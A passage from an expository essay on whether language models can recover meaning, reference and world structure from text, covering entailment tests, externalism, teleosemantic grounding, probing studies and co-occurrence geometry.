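Neighbour lists capture which words go together, but inferentialists care most about which sentences follow from which. One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is. *John has at least two cats* entails *John has at least one cat*, but not the reverse. Distances between vectors can't capture this difference.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that under certain assumptions about speakers, the probabilities of whole texts contain enough information to decide whether any sentence entails any other. The proof applies to an ideal language model, which gives each text exactly the probability with which speakers produce it.

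Their simplest speakers choose at random, with equal chances, among the sentences they believe. If p(xy) is the probability that a text starts with sentence x followed by sentence y, then:

x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

In words, someone who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x.

Suppose each person believes that John has no cats, one cat or two, and that these three beliefs are equally common. The language has three sentences, plus an end marker that counts as true whatever the speaker believes.

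| Speaker believes John has | Sentences the speaker can choose | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| no cats | "none", end | 1/2 |
| one cat | "at least one", end | 1/2 |
| two cats | "at least one", "at least two", end | 1/3 |

Only a speaker who believes there are two cats can say "at least two" and then "at least one". A third of speakers believe this, and they choose each sentence with probability 1/3, so the probability of the pair is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. The probability of saying "at least two" twice is also 1/27, for the same reason. The two probabilities are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one".

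In the other order, "at least one" followed by "at least two" again has probability 1/27. But speakers who believe there is one cat can also say "at least one" twice, and they contribute 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. Adding the 1/27 from those who believe there are two cats gives "at least one" said twice a probability of 13/108, more than three times as much. The two probabilities differ, so "at least one" doesn't entail "at least two".

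The general proof works the same way. Every belief state in which x and y are both true adds the same amount to p(xy) as to p(xx). A state in which x is true and y is false adds something to p(xx) and nothing to p(xy), and no state adds to p(xy) without adding to p(xx). So the two totals are equal only if no state has x true and y false, which is what it means for x to entail y. The language model's totals are therefore enough to determine whether x entails y, without access to anyone's beliefs.

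### Speakers with something to say

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to, and Merrill and colleagues built this into a second kind of speaker. A speaker with beliefs w, who has already said x, says y next with a probability proportional to

exp(α × I(y | x; w) − c(y))

I is the amount that y adds to what the listener has already learned from x about the speaker's beliefs. The cost c(y) might be the length of the sentence, and α sets how much the speaker cares about informing the listener. For these speakers the test becomes:

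x entails y exactly when p(xy) / p(x END) = p(yy) / p(y END)

Each side compares saying y with stopping. After *I have two cats*, neither saying *I have a cat* nor stopping adds information, so the choice depends only on the effort of saying the sentence. The same is true after *I have a cat*, when the speaker could repeat it or stop, so the two ratios are equal. The ratios differ when y is *One is orange*, because that sentence adds information after *I have two cats* but not after itself.

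The "exactly when" is slightly too strong, as an erratum to the paper notes. The ratios can also match when y nearly contradicts x. In that case, most belief states that fit x rule out y, which lowers the first ratio. But y is very informative in the few that remain, which raises the same ratio, and the two effects can cancel.

A researcher who ran the test by counting sentences would soon run out of text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. They assumed that guessing each word is about as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely words, so each extra word multiplies the number of training sentences needed by 21.

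Language models can do better than counting because they estimate probabilities for sentences they have never seen. In an artificial language with three belief states and seven possible utterances, even a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than raw counts did. English is harder because the test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says a sentence twice in a row. This happens so rarely that a model can get the probability badly wrong with almost no increase in its training loss, so Merrill and colleagues doubted that the neural models of the time would pass.

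They also proved, much more generally, that a test on text probabilities exists for any relation between the meanings of sentences, as long as a difference in that relation always changes how likely some text is. The assumption is modest, but the proof doesn't provide the test, and there may be no practical way to compute it.

### The test on real models

Two years later, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test for informative speakers on six families of language models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2. They took pairs of English sentences that people had labelled as entailed or not, and scored each pair by subtracting the logarithm of the second ratio from the logarithm of the first. Entailed pairs should score near zero, and pairs in which the second sentence adds something new should score higher.

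They measured success with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random entailed pair scores above a random non-entailed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every entailed pair scores below every non-entailed one. Leaving contradictions aside, the theory predicts a value below 0.5, but the results on four large collections of sentence pairs were generally above 0.5. The test could therefore detect entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted, because the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than the theory predicts.

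The pattern was much the same when Merrill and colleagues removed contradictions, which ought to score low on any theory, from the non-entailed pairs. The scores also did better than a baseline based on sentence length. Shared vocabulary could also explain the pattern, since an entailed sentence often reuses words from the one before it. Passive sentences in a smaller set of tests help check this. *Olivia saw Mia* entails *Mia was seen* but not *Olivia was seen*, and both repeat one name. The reversed test worked on these too. It failed on sentences with *and* and *or*, where the original sign did better. For example, *I saw James* entails *I saw James or Olivia*, but the second sentence would be an odd thing to add after the first.

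The problem is probably the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. Merrill and colleagues looked in books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. The rate ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. On a fairly cautious estimate, their idealized speakers would produce at most about one such sentence in 22,000, or 0.005%. In one example, a restaurant reviewer complained that a beer had a lemon in it and then added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another reviewer described at length what was wrong with some oysters and ended by saying they were disappointing.

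About 44% of these sentences were plain repetition, but repetition probably doesn't explain the reversed sign. People may repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, but the sign stayed reversed when the researchers cancelled out this motive by stating the first sentence several times before the second. They think explanations are a more likely cause, because describing the oysters first makes the conclusion easier to take in and so gives the speaker more reason to state it. The largest models gave lower scores when an irrelevant sentence about James in Tokyo came between *Olivia lives in Paris* and *Olivia lives in France*, which the researchers call weak evidence for this idea. They don't have a full account of why the sign varies, and errors in the models' probability estimates could also be responsible.

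All the models in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact scores are out of date. The trend may matter more. On the large collections, models that predicted text better also did better on the reversed test, which supports the idea that learning to predict text involves learning something about entailment. This doesn't show that the original equation was right, and it leaves a gap in the argument that meaning can be recovered from text alone. The researchers knew that the sign was reversed only because people had already labelled the pairs. Someone with the probabilities but no labels would have followed the theory and mostly got entailment backwards.

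### Consistent but false

Even for ideal speakers and an ideal model, the equation recovers relations between sentences but not which sentences are true. Merrill and colleagues note that their speakers only have to believe what they say. In the cat example, the calculation doesn't depend on how many cats John has. If he has none, two-thirds of the speakers are wrong, but "at least two" followed by "at least one" still has a probability of 1/27.

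Suppose a rumour spreads and 90% of people now believe that John has two cats, with 5% holding each of the other beliefs. "At least two" now begins 30% of all texts, up from 11%. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" and the probability of "at least two" said twice both rise to 1/10. Because the two probabilities are still equal, they still show that "at least two" entails "at least one". A model trained on this text would correctly learn which sentences entail which. It would also learn that people often say "at least two", which reflects the rumour, but it could not tell from either pattern that John has no cats.

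Relations between sentences also hold in fiction. Merrill and colleagues illustrate their idea of a belief state with a poem in the voice of the legendary Viking Ragnar Loðbrók, which they treat as text from a speaker with Ragnar's beliefs. If Ragnar swung his sword, then he had a sword, and this holds in the legend whether or not he existed.

Entailment constrains truth by ruling out some combinations of true and false sentences. If "John has at least two cats" is true, "John has at least one cat" can't be false. So a single fact from outside the text can settle many other claims, and a model that has learned these relations is well placed to use that fact. But the relations alone are consistent both with John having two cats and with his having none. To favour the right possibility, a model also needs some connection between what people write and how things are.

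## The case that language models inherit reference from the people who wrote the text

The history of the words themselves may provide this connection. People who know almost nothing about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano can still use his name to talk about him. In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this with a view known as externalism, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. On Kripke's account, Peano's parents gave him a name, which then passed from speaker to speaker. Someone who uses the name today refers to Peano because this chain of use leads back to him.

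Putnam made a similar point about *water* by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before either planet discovers chemistry, people on both could have the same beliefs about what they call *water*. Even so, the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids the two communities have been talking about.

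### Joining the chain

In 2024 the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models. Bender and Koller had argued that a model's training data contain only form. Mandelkern and Linzen replied, in a passage that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, that the data are "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". In their example, Luke first learns of Peano from a one-sentence article, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only belief about Peano is false, but when he repeats the sentence he is still talking about Peano. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence, it isn't obvious why a model trained on thousands of pages about Peano couldn't.

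Kripke thought that, besides the chain, people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If he heard the name *Napoleon* and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he said, he would not meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention must be very lightweight, because many speakers couldn't put it into words. It may be no more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they see no clear argument either way on whether models can have such an intention.

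Hattiangadi and Schoubye think speakers need more specific intentions than that. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must have helped to fix what *bat* meant. They think a model has nothing that could do this, because it encodes *bat* as the same vector in both senses. The embedding that enters the first layer is the same in both senses, but the activations depend on context. A difference between activations is not obviously an intention, though, so this reply answers only part of the objection.

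Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that history is too coarse to fix reference even for human words. *Water* refers to H₂O rather than XYZ partly because only H₂O is part of the word's history on Earth. But every sample of water that anyone has named also contained oxygen, so a chain that leads back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen, which *water* does not refer to. Ordinary speakers may defer to chemists, who wouldn't call pure oxygen water, but chemists use the word loosely when they want a warm bath for a reaction and more strictly when they study isotopes. Something has to determine which uses are the right ones to defer to, and it is hard to see how anything could do that without beliefs or intentions.

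This is a good argument against the idea that history alone fixes reference, but a weaker one against the idea that models borrow reference. English speakers have somehow settled that *water* means H₂O and not oxygen, and a model would only have to inherit the result. Ostertag accepts that models could do so if they could intend to follow the community's usage. They could also do so if borrowing a word required no such intention, as the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch maintain.

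Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistics as English text, a model trained on that text would plausibly have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this to show that models are not sensitive to whether their outputs make sense to people. The example is weaker as an argument about reference, because externalists expect such cases. For example, speakers on Earth and Twin Earth have the same beliefs but refer to different liquids.

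Externalism is disputed. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, answer Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position. Internalists locate a word's meaning in the speaker's mind, so they deny that a chain of use outside the speaker can give the word its meaning.

### Five things called grounding

Even if a model's words refer to Peano, the activations inside it may not be about him. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version came out in February 2026, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether a model's vectors can be about things in the world, regardless of the meaning people read into them. They don't claim that models understand language or have minds.

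Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the word *grounding* for five different things:

| Sense of grounding | What it connects a representation of *dog* to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | sensory representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | other words, such as *pet* and *furry* |
| Communicative | another speaker's use of the concept, as the two settle what they mean |
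| Epistemic | stored information about dogs, for example in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding can solve the grounding problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. A database entry about dogs needs a connection to dogs as much as the word does. So does a mental image of a dog, so they think Harnad's proposal to tie words to the senses leaves the problem unsolved. If the image is about dogs because dogs caused it, a state that isn't an image might be about dogs for the same reason. They make a partial exception for words such as *and*, whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them.

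### A link and a job

Their account of referential grounding comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by what it has the function of doing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* gives two conditions:

1. The state stands in a suitable causal-informational relation to something in the world.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

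Smoke meets the first condition, since fire causes it and its presence is evidence of fire. But every effect carries some information about its cause in this way. Information of this kind also leaves no room for mistakes, because when smoke misleads someone, the mistake is in that person's interpretation.

The second condition allows for mistakes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals still have hearts because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, evolution kept certain cells in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges. When an optical illusion makes these cells respond to an edge that isn't there, they misrepresent the scene.

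The first condition is fairly easy for language models to meet, because text carries information about the world its writers describe, and training passes some of it on to the model. This connection to the world is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it. Unlike a person, though, a model has only indirect connections, a difference that Coelho Mollo and Millière call substantial.

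The second condition is harder. Training selects among internal states, since it strengthens the ones that lead to better outputs and weakens the rest. But a state might be strengthened because it carries information about uranium, or only because it carries information about the word *uranium*.

### What prediction selects for

Developers first train a model by scoring only how well it predicts the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively than elsewhere, that even this training can sometimes select for information about the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can save a lot of capacity by representing the situation and working out the likely descriptions from it.

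The board game Othello has far fewer possible positions than possible games. A game lasts up to 60 moves, and with about ten legal moves at each turn there would be around 10⁶⁰ possible games. Each of the board's 64 squares is black, white or empty, so there are at most 3⁶⁴ positions, or about 3 × 10³⁰. The legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so a model that works out the position can ignore how the game got there.

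In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on only lists of Othello moves, and found that its activations encoded the state of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the activations that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test on seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), and concluded that they also learn the layout of the board.

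So prediction can favour a state that tracks the situation behind the text. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas text about Australia can be wrong. Suppose 70% of the writers who name Australia's capital write *Sydney* and 30% write *Canberra*, the correct answer. A model that gives *Sydney* a probability of 0.7 and *Canberra* 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that gives *Sydney* 0.01 and *Canberra* 0.99 has an average loss of about 4.7 bits, so training would push a model towards the popular mistake.

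Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about frogs. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving things, which are usually flies, and it isn't clear whether its brain state represents flies or just small dark things. One common answer is that the state represents food, because frogs that swallowed pellets instead of flies went hungry. A model has nothing that corresponds to hunger during text prediction, because it gets the same reward for matching a false sentence as for matching a true one.

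The penalty applies only to the model's output, however, and an internal state can still help the model predict other text. Australia's government appears in many kinds of text besides remarks about the capital. Reporters file stories from parliament in Canberra, ministers fly there and embassies print their addresses. A state that carries information about where the government sits would help to predict text about all of these, even if people kept saying *Sydney* in conversation. If everyone repeated a mistake and no other writing contradicted it, I would not expect the model to have such a state, because carrying the truth would not lower the prediction error.

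Training a model to predict text therefore favours information about the world only where the facts have shaped the text in several ways that one compact state can capture. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is more sceptical and concludes that the internal states of models trained only on prediction represent co-occurrence statistics.

### What human feedback selects for

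Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on post-training. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and the training algorithm then makes answers like the chosen one more probable. Suppose they choose only for accuracy. Training will then preserve an internal state that carries information about uranium if it helps the model say true things about uranium. Success now depends on facts about uranium, not just on what somebody wrote, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the state has acquired the function of carrying that information.

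But judges choose the answer they believe to be accurate, so a judge who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward *Sydney*. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that training on such judgments redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that the model's selection history gets its connection to the world from the human judges, whereas teleosemantics became credible through its application to animals that had to find food and escape danger themselves.

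How much this matters depends on how the judges choose. If they look up the answer in a reliable source, the facts about Australia help explain which states survive, even though the facts act through a person. If they rely on a shared misconception, only that misconception explains which states survive. Borrowing is not a decisive objection, since the proposal is that models inherit their connection to the world from people. But it means that post-training gives states the function of following the facts only on subjects where the judges' choices followed the facts.

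Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It would give the same answers, yet on their account its states would be about nothing, because no selection gave them a function. They accept this strange consequence of making function depend on history. It follows that nobody could establish reference by examining a model's activations alone, since the two models' activations would be identical.

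### Words without thoughts

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that language models can use words meaningfully because a public language already exists for them to use. He doubts that models have thoughts about things, and he thinks theories of mental content are the wrong tool for deciding whether a model's words mean anything. An ant that happens to trace an English sentence in the sand has not used English, but a model's sentences, unlike the ant's, get their form from earlier uses of the same words.

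Grindrod draws on the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished between producers of a name, who know the person and supply information about them, and consumers, who rely on that information. Peano's colleagues were producers, and a student who reads about him today is a consumer. Grindrod argues that a model can't be a producer but can still use the name meaningfully. He draws a similar conclusion from the theory of the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that words, like hearts, have functions that explain why they persist. The word *dog* has survived because it helps people communicate about dogs, and it had this function long before language models existed.

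Grindrod's view avoids the difficulty about what training selects for, but it doesn't settle what a model's activations represent. If it is right, a model's sentence "Paris is in France" can be about Paris whether or not any state inside the model is. Researchers who want to know what an activation represents still need something like Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the physicist Joo Yull Rhee objects to picturing reference as a single line from a word to a thing. People judge whether someone is talking about Paris by what that person can do with the word, such as telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accepting corrections and keeping to the subject. These abilities rest on a pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses that Rhee calls a referential profile. Models lack the parts of the profile that come from perception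 and personal memory, but training can turn the parts that people have left in language into stable relations between vectors. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference.

Profiles can be more or less detailed, which fits the mixed abilities of language models better than a yes or no. They also help explain how a model picks the right city for an ambiguous name like *Paris*, whereas a chain of use explains only how the name is connected to both cities. But as an account of reference itself, the proposal has trouble with Luke, whose only belief about Peano is false and who couldn't tell Peano from any other mathematician. If Luke still refers to Peano, a rich profile is a sign of competence with a name but isn't needed to refer with it.

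### Being about Peano and being right about him

Luke's sentence that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete is false because his word *Peano* traces back to Peano. If the word referred to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, the sentence would be about Gödel, and it would be true. If a model inherits the name, its sentences about Peano also have truth conditions, so they can be false, and a reader can correct them by finding out what Peano did.

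But people can pass on a name's reference whether or not they are well informed about its bearer. The article that misled Luke connects its readers to Peano just as Peano's own papers do. A model trained on a thousand copies of the article would refer to Peano as successfully as one trained on his papers, but it would be much more likely to make false claims about him.

Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than a chain: a state must also carry information about the thing it represents. They stress that grounding does not depend on the model's accuracy. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have grounded states, provided that training selected those states for the information they carry. For example, a state can have the function of tracking facts about Australia even if it tracks them poorly. How well it can track them depends partly on how much information about Australia the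 text contains.

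## How much of the world's structure can be recovered from word co-occurrence

The sceptics and their opponents disagree about what information text contains. Bender and Koller's argument works only if expressions alone carry too little information to show what they are about. Piantadosi and Hill's argument depends on text preserving the relations between people's concepts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's depends on text carrying information about the world.

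Geography is a good test because everyone agrees where cities are. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations. For places not used to train the probes, the predictions accounted for 88% to 91% of the variation in coordinates. Similar probes accounted for 79% to 84% of the variation in historical figures' dates of death. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

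### From counts to circles

Counts of which words appear near each other are enough to produce a map of this kind, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They start from a table with a row and a column for every word. The entry for words i and j is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)] / ½ [P(i, j) + P(i) × P(j)]

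This compares the same two probabilities as PMI and is close to PMI when they are similar, but it always stays between −2 and 2. In the earlier example, *coffee* and *cup* co-occurred 20 times, compared with the 2 expected by chance, so their entry is 18/11, or about 1.6.

Word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern with one number for each word. Multiplying the matrix by this pattern gives the same pattern, scaled by a number called its eigenvalue. As in latent semantic analysis, the embedding keeps only the patterns with large eigenvalues, which account for most of the matrix.

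Four season words are enough to show what happens. Suppose each word's entry with itself is 1, with the seasons next to it 0.2, and with the opposite season −0.6. The row for *spring* is then 1, 0.2, −0.6, 0.2. The matrix has four patterns:

| Pattern | *spring* | *summer* | *autumn* | *winter* | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| spring against autumn | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.6 |
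| summer against winter | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.6 |
| alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

We can check the second one by multiplying the row for *spring* by the pattern, which gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + (−0.6) × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, or 1.6 times spring's value in the pattern.

Each pattern, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every word. The first pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The last has an eigenvalue of zero, so it contributes nothing. The other two put *spring* at (0.89, 0), *summer* at (0, 0.89), *autumn* at (−0.89, 0) and *winter* at (0, −0.89). These are the corners of a square, with the seasons in order around it.

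The two patterns that remain are waves. Over the year, one goes 1, 0, −1, 0 and the other 0, 1, 0, −1, which are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points. Karkada and colleagues prove that waves always appear when words are evenly spaced around a cycle and their co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them. Replacing every month with the next one leaves such a matrix unchanged, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under that shift. In Wikipedia, months co-occur less the further apart they are, in a way that gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues. The slowest pair puts the twelve months in a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it.

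Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Places vary in two directions, and their leading patterns are broad gradients across the map. A linear probe can add up these wave-like patterns to approximate latitude or longitude, much as sine waves can be added to approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model.

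What people choose to write about also affects the shapes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

### Removing the months from each other's company

Perhaps the circle only reflects lists and date ranges in which *January* stands next to *February*. To find out, Karkada and colleagues took the matrix for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only as often as chance predicts. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The plot leaves out *May*, which is also a verb.)

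The circle survives because the season affects many other words. *Ski* appears more with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* does the reverse. Embeddings with 25,000 dimensions would have room to reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, but those with 1,000 have room only for patterns that many words share, such as the time of year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were not.

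The order of the months affects which words occur together throughout the text, including in sentences that mention only one month or none. A learner can therefore recover the order without reading any statement of it. This bears on Bender and Koller's premise that form carries too little information to learn meaning from.

### Analogies and family trees

Word vectors are famous for a kind of arithmetic: the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lands close to *queen*. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, trace this to co-occurrence too. In their model, each word has a list of attributes, such as royal or not and feminine or not, and each attribute multiplies the word's chance of appearing near other words by its own factor. PMI is a logarithm, so it turns these factors into sums. For any neighbouring word x, this gives

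PMI(queen, x) − PMI(king, x) = PMI(woman, x) − PMI(man, x)

Changing masculine to feminine then shifts the vector by the same amount whether or not the person is royal. The analogy is exact in the model but approximate in Wikipedia, and embeddings made from the logarithm of the ratios completed more analogies than those made from the raw ratios. Like the circle of months, the analogies persist when researchers remove co-occurrences of the paired words, such as *king* with *queen*.

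Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended the approach to categories. They used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in WordNet's category tree co-occur more often on average. From this, they proved that in an idealized tree the leading patterns separate the broadest categories. In their example, one pattern separates plants from animals, the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and later ones separate daisies from poppies. Embeddings built from co-occurrence counts and the output vectors of a Gemma model both matched these predictions much better than the same vectors with the words shuffled.

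All three theories are about word embeddings. None explains how a language model uses context to identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word, or proves that the similar shapes in its activations arise in the same way. But they show that simple methods can extract the structure of calendars, maps and family trees from text.

### Countries rather than coordinates

Finding a map in a language model's activations is weaker evidence about the model if counting words can also produce one. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static (context-independent) vectors from word2vec and a similar method called GloVe, representing each place name by the average of its words' vectors. The vectors accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death. Some of the clues are odd. The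 vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for the American universities *ucla* and *purdue*.

Llama 2 did much better, but mostly by putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of places in each place's country would account for about 96% of the variation. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and actual latitude was only 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, the predictions for that continent were worse than guessing its average position, whichever vectors the probe used.

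Part of Llama 2's advantage came from distinguishing places that share a name. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which give places with the same name different vectors. These accounted for 79% of the variation in coordinates, against about 90% for Llama 2 on the same places. Llama 2's typical error was still much smaller, at 758 km compared with 2,448 km.

Even if the map is only word association, it still bears on Bender and Koller's premise, which is about what text contains, because a map that such crude methods can extract must be in the text. The comparison is stronger evidence against the claim that a language model has built a single coordinate system for the world, because a probe trained on such a system should predict locations better on a continent left out of the probe's training data.

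### The same structure with different labels

Even if text preserved every relation among things in the world, it might not settle which things the words are about. If the four seasons are placed at the corners of a square, a quarter turn moves *spring* to where *summer* was and leaves every distance the same. Of the 24 ways to assign the four words to the corners, eight fit the co-occurrence matrix perfectly. Likewise, flipping a map of the United States from east to west would leave the distances between states unchanged, so a theory based only on distance would predict the same co-occurrences.

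More words can help, since *ski* often appears near *winter*, but only if the meaning of *ski* is already fixed. The mathematician Max Newman raised the general problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection of enough things can have any structure, if any relation between them counts. So if we know only that the world has a certain structure, we know almost nothing about it except how many things it contains.

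Hilary Putnam later applied a similar idea to language. Suppose *Paris* referred to Rome and *Rome* to Paris, and *is in France* applied to Rome but not to Paris. "Paris is in France" would still be true. Putnam showed that with suitable changes to the other words, every sentence could keep its truth value while its words referred to the wrong things. If so, even a complete list of true sentences would not fix what their words refer to.

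### Matching words to pictures without captions

Researchers can test relabelling in practice by trying to match a space of word vectors to a space of image vectors from a separately trained model, without being told which words go with which pictures. If the structures of the two spaces are distinctive enough, the right match should fit best.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match images to text without paired examples, using categories such as *cat*, *dog* and *airplane*. They averaged the image vectors for each category, did the same for text descriptions, and measured how similar the categories were to each other in each space. Cats are closer to dogs than to airplanes in both. The researchers then searched for the matching between image and text categories that made the two sets of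 similarities agree best. Ten categories can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, so the search is hard. Its results were often well above chance, but success depended heavily on the choice of categories.

Matching individual pictures to sentences is harder. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) first matched broad clusters in the two spaces, then refined the match item by item. They measured the share of candidates that ranked above the true one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect match 0. Their average was 0.154, so in a set of 1,000 captions, about 154 would rank above the right one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, scored 0.0006.

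A month later, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, got much closer by combining several models on each side before matching. When they matched one image model with one text model at a time, 68 of 105 attempts failed, where failure means that more than 5% of captions ranked above the right one. None failed after pooling, and the average error fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099. A wrong match can also get a high score on the measure their method maximizes, which is an example of the relabelling problem. They could detect failures by checking whether other pairs of models supported the same match.

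These results answer one version of the objection well. Real structure is much less symmetrical than the four seasons, and most ways of relabelling it fit badly. However, the experiments used favourable text, because people wrote the captions while looking at pictures. The researchers did keep each picture's own caption out of the fitting data.

These experiments don't answer Newman's objection, which allowed any relation to count. Under a strange enough measure of similarity, the word *dog* could match pictures of airplanes perfectly. The experiments rule this out by using the similarities that image models learned from photographs, so part of the answer comes from outside the text. Part of the answer to Putnam's argument also comes from outside the text. An externalist can reply that *Paris* refers to Paris because that city, and not Rome, lies at the start of the word's chain of use. Putnam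 objected that the word *cause* can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis answered that the causal connection itself fixes reference, whatever anyone's sentences about it mean. If Lewis is right, a word's history connects it to a thing, while structure carries information about what the thing is like.

### Smells and movements

Text may carry some parts of the world's structure better than others. Given Harnad's point about sensorimotor grounding, smells and bodily movements are an obvious place to look for gaps. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) argues that if the representations of grounded and ungrounded systems did not measurably differ, there would be little basis for claiming that grounding matters.

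*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with human ratings from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. The models got the same instructions as the people. For example, both were asked to rate how exciting or calming a word is, and how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

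People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that it did:

| Kind of feature | Features × models | No evidence of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor, such as emotion and size | 7 × 4 = 28 | 16 |
| Sensory, such as smell and touch | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 |
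| Motor, such as hand and foot movements | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 |

All six sensory and motor successes came from GPT-4, which was also trained on images. The other models were GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini, and all four are now several generations old.

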